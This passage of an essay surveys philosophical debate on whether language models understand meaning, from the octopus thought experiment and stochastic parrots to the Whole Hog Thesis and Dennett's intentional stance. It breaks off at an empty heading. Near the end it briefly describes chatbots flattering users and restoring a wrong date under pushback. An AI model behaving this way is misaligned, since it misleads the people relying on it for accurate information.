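Harnad suggested that neural networks, the broad type of program that includes language models, could learn the filters. He did not count such networks as symbol systems in his strict sense, because their connections don't combine according to a formal grammar with a systematic interpretation. A language model is therefore not quite the kind of program he was criticising. But one trained only on text has a very similar problem, because it can relate text only to more text. In 2023, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named this the "vector grounding problem", after the vectors, or lists of numbers, that such models use in place of symbols.

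A dictionary is also a poor comparison for trillions of tokens of ordinary writing. Ordinary writing shows which words occur together and how often, what people say next, and the different ways they describe the same event. This leaves open whether a learner could work out the meanings from it.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Alexander Koller, a fellow computational linguist, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could not learn meaning. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A.

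The octopus then starts answering in B's place, and A doesn't notice at first. One day A says that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and doesn't know what the words refer to. It also doesn't know what rope and coconuts are, so it cannot suggest building a catapult from them.

The story illustrates an argument with two premises. Bender and Koller's first premise is that meaning is a relation between the form of an expression, such as its letters or sounds, and something outside language. That something is what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns the world. Their second premise is that nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it. For example, a complete list of the locker numbers in a school doesn't reveal what is in the lockers. They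 conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

The bear example adds the prediction that the octopus will fail to give a useful reply when a request is new and important. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current chatbots respond with sensible advice. Bender can explain the change by pointing out that today's models have trained on many pages about bears, whereas the octopus had only heard two people chatting. That explanation is fair, but it weakens the story as support for the general argument. If more text turns a useless reply into a useful one, the octopus may have failed because it had too little text rather than because text is the wrong kind of evidence. Bender and Koller can still say that useful advice doesn't amount to understanding, but then the bear example no longer supports their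 argument.

### "Stochastic parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a March 2021 paper by Bender and three co-authors, gave this view its slogan. Much of the paper concerns other problems, such as biased training data and the harm large models do to the climate. Before publication, Google withdrew its approval and told the co-authors it employed to remove their names. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later lost their jobs at Google, and both regard this as retaliation.

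By the definition Weil quotes, a stochastic parrot stitches together sequences of words using information about how probably they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, but Bender would presumably also call a model a parrot if it always picked its most probable token. The important part of the definition is its last clause, which is the conclusion of the octopus argument. A writer who calls a model a stochastic parrot asserts that it handles words without reference to their meaning, much as McDermott's programmer asserted the opposite by naming a loop UNDERSTAND.

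Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded in December 2022 with the tweet "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender objected that people who say this lower their estimate of human beings to match what a language model can do. The tweet is a weak argument because it offers no evidence that people are stochastic parrots. A more serious opponent would accept that people grasp meanings and ask whether training on text might produce something similar.

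Deflationists also need to explain why the output seems so meaningful. Many point to ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, whose users credited it with understanding and empathy. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression can be false. But if deflationists count good conversation as an illusion however good it gets, their case against understanding must rest on other evidence.

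### Meaning as a word's place among other words

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, disputes the premise that meaning must connect words with something outside language. He told Weil that this was a "narrow position". He prefers to describe a word's meaning by the contexts in which it appears, but he said it was difficult to define meaning itself when she asked him to.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill developed a fuller version in 2022, based on the older philosophical idea of conceptual role, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "checkmate" means, for example, is largely a matter of knowing how it relates to kings, threats, legal moves and the end of a game. The idea has clear advantages over a theory that relies on reference alone. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns to refer to, and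 "the morning star" differs in meaning from "the evening star" although both are the planet Venus.

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, Bender and Koller cannot reach their conclusion from the way a model was trained. The relevant evidence is how the model's internal states relate to one another, and one has to look inside the model to find it. The locker comparison also fails, because locker numbers are arbitrary, whereas the relations among words partly reflect relations among things. For example, people write that ice and snowmen melt in the sun because both do.

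Meaning probably involves more than conceptual role, however. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same conclusions from the word "water", even though it refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Since the word has the same conceptual role on both planets, something else must determine what it refers to.

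### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Putnam's example also suggests a way for a language model's words to refer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two patterns that look the same. At a picnic, ants happen to crawl into the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern doesn't refer to anybody, but Luke's message refers to the mathematician Peano. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it.

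Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained this mistake. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. When Luke uses the name, it still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they rely on people who can. Reference of this kind doesn't require contact with the thing or much knowledge of it.

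The sentences in a language model's training text come from people whose names and nouns already refer to things, so the model receives more than mere shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They think its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) challenges that step. It points to a condition set by Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this theory of reference, that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as the others do. Luke presumably has that intention, but a language model may not. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a more demanding condition, that the speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits his main beliefs, because Luke's beliefs would then make "Peano" refer to Gödel. Kripke's weaker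 condition is harder to dismiss. If an intention is a state that guides behaviour in a certain way, researchers could look for one in a model, but someone who thinks that intentions require a conscious subject will expect them to find nothing.

If a model's words do inherit their reference, its output can be true or false in its own right, and the description "without any reference to meaning" would be wrong. But this would not show that the model understands what the output means. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and the words in a printed encyclopedia refer to thousands of people although the book understands none of its entries.

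Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection inside the model instead. They draw on theories that explain what a state is about by the function it acquired. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier hearts to be passed on. Similarly, when developers adjust a chatbot towards answers that people rate highly, and people favour true answers, training may preserve an internal state because it corresponds to some fact in the world. That state would then have the function of representing the fact. The proposal has the merit of relying on a real difference between pretraining and later training. But raters can reward only what seems true to them, and they also like polite or flattering answers. Some states may therefore have acquired the function of tracking the raters' approval, and finding out which would require examining particular cases.

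### Models that process images and use tools

The octopus argument concerns systems trained on form alone, but many current models are trained on more than form. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "LLM" (large language model) sometimes only for systems that handle just language, and sometimes also for systems that process images or commands for tools. Developers also place a model inside a program called a harness, which passes the model's output to other software and returns the results. Such a system can write code, run it, read the error message and try again.

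Training on images matters most for Harnad's argument. A model trained on photographs with captions may learn features that separate horses from mules and link them to the word "horse", which is close to what he said a grounded word requires. If it does, his argument no longer gives a reason to deny that the model's words are grounded, at least for things that cameras can show. Words such as "debt" or "therefore" would still have to get their meaning from combinations with other words, but in his theory that is also how such words get their meaning for people.

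Bender and Koller's argument also assumes a system trained only on form, which these systems are not. They could reply that a caption is another piece of form, and that a photograph of a stick does not reveal what a speaker intends by mentioning one. Bender's wider view of language supports this reply. In a public debate with Manning in 2022, she described language as something people do together, by attending to the same things and working towards agreement on what they have communicated. She argued that children learn language with the people who look after them, while Manning compared their learning to the way a language model learns from text. If understanding language requires joint attention, adding pictures won't supply it, though a robot that learned words by playing with people might come closer.

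None of this would persuade Searle, because the image and the error message both reach the program as numbers, which the man in the room could process without knowing where they came from. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images and a body are not sufficient, but they also consider them unnecessary, since a text-only model could represent things in the world if training gave its states the right function. On their view, multimodal models are less important than Harnad or the engineers might suppose.

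### Knowledge as something living beings have

Other deflationists argue that understanding requires life and action, which language models lack. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they defined by a set of abilities, such as summarising a text or answering questions across many subjects. They then asked how this knowledge might relate to people's knowledge of the world.

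Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied that language models know nothing at all. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools have no destination to reach or debt to pay. The three hold that a language model is a tool of the same kind. In their view, knowing is part of how living beings find their way in a world where things can go well or badly for them. A model's ability to produce the right text is therefore something for people to use, and calling it knowledge credits the model with knowledge that belongs to its makers and users.

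The comparison is fair to a point, because a map and a model both contain information that people collected. But a map cannot answer a question its maker never considered, or find a mistake in a reader's proposed route. Yildirim and Paul can say that these abilities are exactly what they meant by instrumental knowledge, and that a model has them even if we refuse the word. A model in a harness can also do some of what a map can't. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt. A software agent that books a train and changes the booking after a cancellation fits this definition well enough.

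Goddu, Noë and Thompson need not deny any of that. The agent books the train because somebody wants to travel, and nothing happens to the agent if it misses the connection. Their position then depends more on having something at stake than on acting. This is a real difference between a software agent and an animal, and it may well matter for whether the agent can want or care, but its bearing on knowledge is less obvious. A man who no longer cares whether he lives still knows the way to the station. They could answer that he learned it while he did care, but then their requirement is about how knowledge was acquired, and they would have to explain why that history is essential.

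### Which of these arguments could turn out wrong?

Some of these arguments do not depend on how well a machine performs. Searle stipulated that the answers from the room are perfect, so no exam result could refute him. When critics objected that we also judge other people's understanding by their behaviour, he replied that the issue was what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it. He granted that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing more about it, but he would change his mind if he learned that it ran on a formal program.

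Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the same feature explicit in an argument from social practice. He holds that people alone supply the norms in a conversation with a language model. They decide whether an output is correct, they answer for its consequences, and it counts as a reason or as evidence only if they accept it as one. To make a commitment, he argues, a speaker must be in a position where others can demand reasons and impose sanctions. He writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and that more powerful models will not change this. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position. His criterion is coherent and useful for deciding who should be responsible when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but his argument against understanding depends on a definition that Yildirim and Paul have no reason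 to accept.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson's argument also rests mostly on their view of what knowledge is. It would become testable if they added that systems with nothing at stake will always lack some particular skill, such as coping with an unfamiliar kitchen. Harnad's argument is already testable, because he specified what a word needs in order to be grounded, and engineers can try to build a system that provides it. The octopus argument's premise that meaning relates form to something outside language is partly a decision about how to use "meaning". Its claim that a learner with only text will fail at new practical requests is a testable prediction, and it has not held up well in the simple example of the bear.

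An argument that rests on a definition can still be a good one, since some definitions pick out things that matter more than others. But resting on a definition limits what a journalist can conclude from the argument. Readers who learn from a newspaper that an AI system "does not understand" contracts will probably expect it to misread them. Searle's and Fenoglio's arguments, even if entirely correct, don't support that expectation, because they apply equally to a system that never misreads a contract.

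## The case that language models do understand

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what anyone can observe a chatbot doing and conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. On their view, it has knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it means what it says. This goes well beyond Dean Ball's reply to the Associated Press, in which he defended only the words "think" and "understand". Cappelen and Dever think opponents work in the wrong order, because they usually start with a requirement for understanding, such as grounding or being alive, and then argue that language models don't meet it.

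### From one answer to a whole mind

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it replies that the capital is Paris. Cappelen and Dever treat it as a simple observation that ChatGPT understood the question and answered it. They say the same when it suggests how to spend a weekend in Paris, or when it corrects itself after a user points out that it named the wrong author for a book. They then connect these observations to other mental capacities:

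- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

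A reader who accepts the observation about Paris must also accept that the system has beliefs and intentions, or explain which step of the argument fails. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam who agrees that a chatbot answered his question about Spain but denies that it knows anything about Spain. They reply that teachers also infer knowledge from correct answers, and that Adam would have to treat the chatbot's continued success as a fluke.

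They offer these links as evidence, not as definitions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. They argue that Searle's room and the octopus likewise show only that something without a mind could give good answers. To make a stronger case, a sceptic has to name a feature that understanding requires and show that language models lack it. Searle never identified the "causal powers" he credited to brains, so by this standard his argument is incomplete.

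The comparison with Jones has a weakness. Detectives know from many solved murders what a knife in the hand usually means. Researchers have no such record for machines that answer questions, because there is no agreed way to confirm which machines understand.

Doubts also add up along a chain of inferences. The argument moves from answering to action, and then to intentions, goals and reasoning. If each of these four steps were 90 per cent certain and had no other support, the whole chain would be only about 66 per cent certain. Cappelen and Dever would answer that the capacities support one another, which is why they argue for all of them at once. But this helps only if some of the evidence comes from outside the chain.

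### Do people mean it, and can they tell?

Cappelen and Dever argue that people speak literally rather than loosely when they say a chatbot "answered". Their test is whether speakers take the claim back when questioned. A man who says his refrigerator is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry, but a man who says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and mention the detailed directions. People also say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", using one verb for both.

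The test is good evidence that speakers are serious, but weaker evidence that chatbots have minds. A walker who says that a map told her the way would probably not take it back either, and "Simon told me the time, and so did the station clock" is an ordinary sentence, yet nobody infers from it that the clock has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot, unlike a clock, can deal with a new question. That is a real difference, but the case then rests on what the chatbot can do, and the way people talk about it adds little.

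Cappelen and Dever also trust people's ability to detect minds, which they estimate is well above 99 per cent accurate. People hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for something that thinks. They argue that a biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and that the way to find out whether someone speaks Mandarin is to have Mandarin speakers talk to them. They think that if aliens landed and talked to us in English, it would be silly to insist on dissecting them before agreeing that they understood us.

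The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a reason for more caution in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit and that the shop might stock it. Developers train language models on human writing, so when a model's output resembles human writing, that is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be if an alien had produced it.

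Cappelen and Dever concede part of this in a note. They write that if people detect minds mainly by recognising other people, they would not be reliable at detecting a mind in something that isn't a person. They doubt that people detect minds this way, because readers attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But authors normally let readers know that such creatures have minds.

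### "It only predicts the next word"

Suppose a woman tells a tourist the way to the station. A neuroscientist could describe this as neurons firing and muscles moving in her throat, without mentioning a station. Even if that description were completely correct, she would still have told him the way. Cappelen and Dever think the same holds for language models. They call it the "Just an X" fallacy to infer that a system cannot understand because a lower-level description of it, such as "it only predicts the next word", is true. They point out that economists and sociologists explain what people do through beliefs and intentions, without starting from the brain.

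Cappelen and Dever accept that facts about a mechanism can sometimes refute a description in mental terms. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, until investigators found that he was responding to small changes in his trainer's posture. Cappelen and Dever then imagine a Clever Mathematician who makes a few marks on a blackboard, watches his colleagues' faces, and continues whichever line makes their eyes light up. Eventually he proves theorems this way, using lemmas he proved earlier by the same method. At some point, they say, he is simply a mathematician. They compare ELIZA to the horse and language models to the mathematician, because the models can produce a vast range of text and respond to fine details.

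Someone who can prove theorems only with his colleagues' help isn't obviously a mathematician, since one might say that they are doing the mathematics and he is writing it down. The case for a language model is stronger in this respect, because it continues to answer questions without help from the people who wrote and rated its training text.

The parallel with neurons is weaker in another respect. "Neurons fired" doesn't compete with "she told him the way", because it offers no other reason why her directions were correct. "It predicts the next word" can suggest another reason why a model's answers are correct, which is that the model produces text like the trillions of words written by people who understood their subjects. Maudlin adds that we have good grounds to think other people produce their answers much as we produce ours, but no such grounds for a machine that engineers built differently.

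Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that a system has to understand sentences to predict the next word really accurately. Suppose an email says that Priya gets back on Thursday and that the meeting is the day after, and then ends "so I'll see you on". The next word is "Friday", and a system that gets such cases right whatever the names and days must somehow work out the day. Keller and Eisenmann also deny that a simple training objective implies an absence of real cognition, and they blame that inference partly on misconceptions about optimisation.

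A model might predict well without understanding if it had stored the answers. Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. No language model is such a table of its training text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far too many to store word for word. Maudlin considers size irrelevant, because the table already shows that good output doesn't prove intelligence. He is right about that, but Cappelen and Dever claim only to have evidence, and the evidence gets stronger when a rival explanation is ruled out. Other rivals remain, such as a large collection of shortcuts that happen to work on most questions. Hinton's argument doesn't exclude them, because no model predicts perfectly, and a fairly good predictor might succeed with shortcuts where a better one could not.

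Queloz and Beckmann reject the unreserved use of "understanding" for models, but they argue that mathematical descriptions leave out something users need. They imagine a doctor who receives a surprising diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to trust it. A description in terms of vectors and probabilities doesn't help her, because it fits the model equally well whether the diagnosis is excellent or absurd. A score of 95 per cent on earlier cases doesn't settle the matter either, since she consulted the model because this case was unusual. She needs to know whether the model's output depends on how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. If she calls this "pattern-matching that tracks the structure of the disease", she is still distinguishing understanding from parroting, but in different words.

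They are right that doctors need a distinction like this, but their argument doesn't show that a given model is on the better side of it. A deflationist could also prefer a new technical term because "understands" leads readers to assume beliefs and intentions as well.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy, published a broader argument from behaviour in *Nature*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* concludes that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do. Its subject is intelligence, but its argument relies partly on how we judge understanding. In the passages that Daily Nous reproduces, the four observe that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour,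 conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they want machines judged the same way.

They look for accumulating evidence rather than relying on a single test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels. The lowest requires literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The four hold that the leading models have reached the two lower levels. Gary Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark scores, even on many tasks, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

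They make much of their case by answering objections. They reply to the charge that models know only words by arguing that language compresses a great deal of knowledge about reality, and that models can apply this knowledge to tasks such as suggesting what a biologist should test next. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts from the article, includes this reply and their complaint that some sceptics respond to each new success by predicting that models will fail at the next step.

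Their answer on world models is less satisfactory. Critics say that language models lack an internal picture of their surroundings. The four reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. With the right entries, Maudlin's look-up table would have this ability without containing a picture of anything. The reply therefore gives critics another fact about the system's answers, when their objection was about what is inside it.

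They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and because Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The alien is the better example because, as Will Conner points out in another comment on Daily Nous, Hawking had a body and decades of experience living in it. Conner adds that people who say a body is necessary often mean that feedback from an environment is necessary. A model in a harness gets some feedback of this kind.

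The four excuse false statements by arguing that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. They excuse slow learning by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, although one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. Both answers defend the claim that a flawed or slow learner can be intelligent. They are less useful for predicting what the system will do next, because its errors may differ from a person's. Another reader, Elisa Freschi, objects that models make mistakes completely unlike ours.

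### Which thing understands?

Cappelen and Dever write about "ChatGPT" and "Claude" as if each were a single agent, but there are at least three candidates for what understands a question.

One candidate is the trained model, meaning the file of parameters. It holds whatever the system retains about French law from one user to the next, so "it knows French law" fits it fairly well. "It understood that Marta is my sister" doesn't fit well, because the parameters stay the same when a user mentions Marta, and the same file may be serving thousands of other people at that moment.

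The sentence about Marta fits a single conversation better, because there the model processes her name together with the question. But a conversation is brief, which makes it odd to credit it with a mind. The same model can also call a proof valid in one conversation and invalid in another. If each conversation is an agent, two agents disagree, but if the model is the agent, it seems to believe a contradiction.

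The remaining candidate is the character the text presents, such as a polite assistant with a name. The same model can also write as a pirate who insists that the Earth is flat. That "belief" belongs to the character, since the model gives the Earth's correct shape as soon as the user ends the game. Cappelen and Dever remark that playing a role would itself require beliefs and intentions, so explaining the behavior as role play doesn't show that there is no mind. But that explanation leaves open whether the beliefs belong to the character or to whatever is playing it.

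A defender of the literal view can reply that we can say Nora understands Mandarin without finding the part of her that does. Saying this works for people because their abilities tend to go together. If Nora can explain a contract, she can usually spot a mistake in it, and she will remember tomorrow what she explained today. Queloz and Beckmann think it is risky to infer one ability from another in language models, which combine many mechanisms of uneven quality. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning while their notes stay on the table. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, yet the jury delivers a single verdict. The question of whether the jury understood the case may then have no simple answer.

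They conclude that the ordinary concept of understanding fits models badly, and they propose adapting it. Someone who wants to keep the ordinary word can still use it for a specific performance, for instance by saying the system understood this clause of the contract in this conversation. That is a smaller claim than the Whole Hog Thesis and doesn't require one lasting agent.

### Has the word changed its meaning?

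If "understands" meant only "gives good answers", many language models would understand many things, but the claim would be trivial. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes a related complaint about the *Nature* article. He distinguishes having intelligence from how we could find out that something has it, and accuses the four of begging the question. *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that they slip from discussing general intelligence to using the technical label "Artificial General Intelligence". Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, says the four start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but respond to critics who mention tasks involving movement by calling that requirement biased towards humans.

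Cappelen and Dever are less open to this charge. They say explicitly that seeming to understand is not the same as understanding, so they allow that they could be wrong. They compare understanding to walking. When engineers built robots that walk, people learned that walking doesn't require muscles, and nobody had to change the meaning of "walk". They think chatbots have likewise shown that understanding doesn't require a human body or upbringing.

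The comparison with walking assumes that understanding can be fully observed, as a robot's walking can. Searle instead compared understanding to a rainstorm, which a computer can only simulate. Watching a chatbot answer questions doesn't tell us which comparison is right.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that their opponents define "understand" too narrowly. They say any proposed requirement has to fit the full variety of people who think and talk. They reject a "shared form of life" as a requirement because people live in very different ways and some avoid company altogether. They object to Bender's emphasis on joint attention because an animal might communicate without guessing what others have in mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views have anthropomorphic assumptions built in. But Cappelen and Dever's test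 can only exclude requirements that some people or animals fail to meet. Every person who has ever understood a sentence was alive, so the test does not count against the position of Goddu, Noë and Thompson.

When an opponent names a reasonable-looking requirement for understanding, Cappelen and Dever sometimes accept it and conclude that the model must meet it. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which the evidence against Smith is strong and somebody objects that the murderer must have owned a gun. It may be right to conclude that Smith owned one. This reasoning is sound when the original evidence is better than the evidence for the objection. For language models, the original evidence is the observation that they understand and answer questions, and the opponent disputes that observation. Cappelen and Dever admit that many readers will find this reply unsatisfying, and they offer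 others.

### Understanding without consciousness or independence

Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument because they consider the subject too hard and doubt that the word refers to a single thing. They also point out that researchers study belief and planning in animals without deciding which animals are conscious. Their readers may already treat consciousness as a separate question. In a survey they cite, only 10.5 per cent of the American adults asked thought ChatGPT was sentient, although people routinely say that it answers their questions.

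The separation is harder to maintain for some of the states they ascribe. They say in a note that it would be natural to extend the argument to emotions, and to the idea that things can go better or worse for a model. Many people would say that an emotion has to be felt. This is less of a problem for belief and understanding, so a more cautious defender could ascribe only those.

Understanding also doesn't imply that a system chooses its own goals. The two defences differ in emphasis here. Cappelen and Dever infer that a model has intentions and goals from the fact that it answers questions. Chen, Belkin and colleagues concede that present models don't form independent goals, and that even agents typically act only after a user starts a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as answering accurately but only when asked. The two positions are compatible if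 Cappelen and Dever mean modest goals, such as answering the question at hand, which a model could have because its developers trained it to answer questions.

If the literal view is correct, a journalist may write that an AI system understood a question, but would need different evidence to write that it taught itself to answer. A pupil, for example, can understand fractions even if her teacher chose every exercise and marked every answer.

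## The case for using mental words without taking them literally

Shevlin's reply to the Associated Press appealed to the familiar habit of using mental words without taking them literally. A gardener can say that her tomatoes want more sun without believing that tomatoes have wishes. Several philosophers and scientists think people can talk about language models in a similar way, but they disagree about what makes this acceptable. Some point to successful prediction, and others to a comparison with acting, a special prefix, or a revised concept of understanding.

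### Three ways to predict a correction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to improve an essay that gives 1991 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. The chatbot tidies the sentences and adds that the Wall fell in 1989. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances. His example was a chess-playing computer, but the stances also apply to the chatbot.

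Someone who takes the physical stance starts from the state of the hardware and applies the laws of nature. For the chatbot, this would mean following electric charges through the chips of a data centre, which is impractical, though possible in principle. The physical stance is more useful when something breaks. For example, a technician who knows that the power has failed can predict that no correction will appear.

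Someone who takes the design stance ignores what the system is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. They can do this in fine detail, by following the program's instructions one multiplication at a time, or more coarsely, by considering what each part is for. If the developers trained the model on encyclopedias and then rewarded accurate answers, it will probably produce 1989.

Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. In this example, the observer assumes that the chatbot believes the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, has noticed a different date in the essay, and wants the essay to be good. The observer therefore predicts that the chatbot will mention the mistake.

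This prediction takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of computers. The same short description suggests that the chatbot will correct the date in a Portuguese essay but leave it alone in a novel set in an invented history. An engineer could predict each reply more accurately by running a copy of the model, but would have to run it again for every new text. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts the strategy as successful if it predicts a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". The predictions don't have to be perfect, but a few lucky guesses are not enough.

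### Why Dennett did not regard it as pretence

In 1971 Dennett avoided saying that chess computers really have beliefs. He wrote that a player could call the computer's states "belief-analogues" and still make the same predictions. He regarded the choice of stance as practical, so a player could treat the computer as a rational opponent while a repairman treated it as a physical object.

Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, belief is an objective matter, but people can detect it only by using the strategy and seeing how well it works.

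He supported this with a story about a prediction contest. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to buy some wine on the way. A Martian who can calculate the path of every particle predicts what will happen next, and so does an Earthling who has heard only her side of the call. The Earthling expects a car to arrive with two people and a bottle. Dennett says, in a passage reproduced on the Lancaster University page *The intentional stance*, that the Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone who lacked the intentional strategy. The Martian can calculate one route to the house, but doesn't see that a traffic jam or a closed shop would probably have led to the same dinner, a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

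Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a chair's centre of gravity by cutting the chair open, yet it helps to explain when the chair will tip over. *Real Patterns* contrasts such useful abstractions with Dennett's "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost, which also has an exact definition but is of no use in science.

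A deflationist can object that this test is far too easy. Dennett applied the strategy to clams, to lightning, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. The philosopher Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that people can decide whether something is an intentional system without asking whether it really has beliefs. If a thermostat passes, a deflationist can accept that a chatbot passes too without conceding anything important.

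Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition, that mental words should capture something the mechanical description leaves out. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and a physiologist may find nothing that unites these actions and sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food then meets the condition. A thermostat has one simple mechanism, so saying that it has beliefs adds nothing. By this standard, it matters whether a chatbot's corrections in different languages and contexts come from one simple mechanism or from many.

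Literalists object from the opposite side that Dennett's test leaves no reason to say "as if". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) starts from cases where a model refers to something new, so it can't have borrowed the reference from its training text. The paper argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than details of the program do. Interpretationism holds that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it, so on this view the model really has them. Anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs. Dennett would have had little reason to disagree in 1981. Someone who wants to keep the "as if" has to explain what a real belief requires beyond a successful interpretation.

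### Where the intentional stance misleads

Suppose the user answers, "No, my professor told me it was 1991." A well-informed agent that wants an accurate essay would stand by 1989. A chatbot may do the same, or it may apologise and put the wrong date back. The design stance makes this mistake easier to anticipate, because developers who reward replies that people like may end up rewarding agreement.

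A defender of the intentional stance can add that the chatbot wants to please the user, and this might well improve later predictions. But Dennett's own rules require a special explanation for any odd desire, and someone who adds a new desire after every surprise is no longer predicting what the chatbot will do.

Memory causes a similar problem. A friend who corrected a date in the essay on Monday would probably recognise it on Friday, but a chatbot without stored notes will process it as new. To predict this, the user needs to know how the product is designed, which they can't work out by reasoning about beliefs and desires.

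*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two ways of arguing against the view that language models have minds. The first is to show that their behaviour breaks down when circumstances change, and the second is to explain the behaviour by causes that don't involve a mind. Breakdowns count directly against taking the intentional stance toward a model, because the stance is justified only by reliable prediction. The causes matter much less, since Dennett thought people could treat a chess computer as an intentional system regardless of how it originated or what it was made of. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models behave consistently enough for goals to explain what they do, and find the evidence suggestive but not decisive.

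The intentional stance therefore seems most reliable for ordinary requests like those the developers trained the system for. It is less reliable when a user pressures the system or assumes it has a human memory. Dennett saw no inconsistency in changing stances, and a careful user will have to do so often.

### Shanahan's reminders

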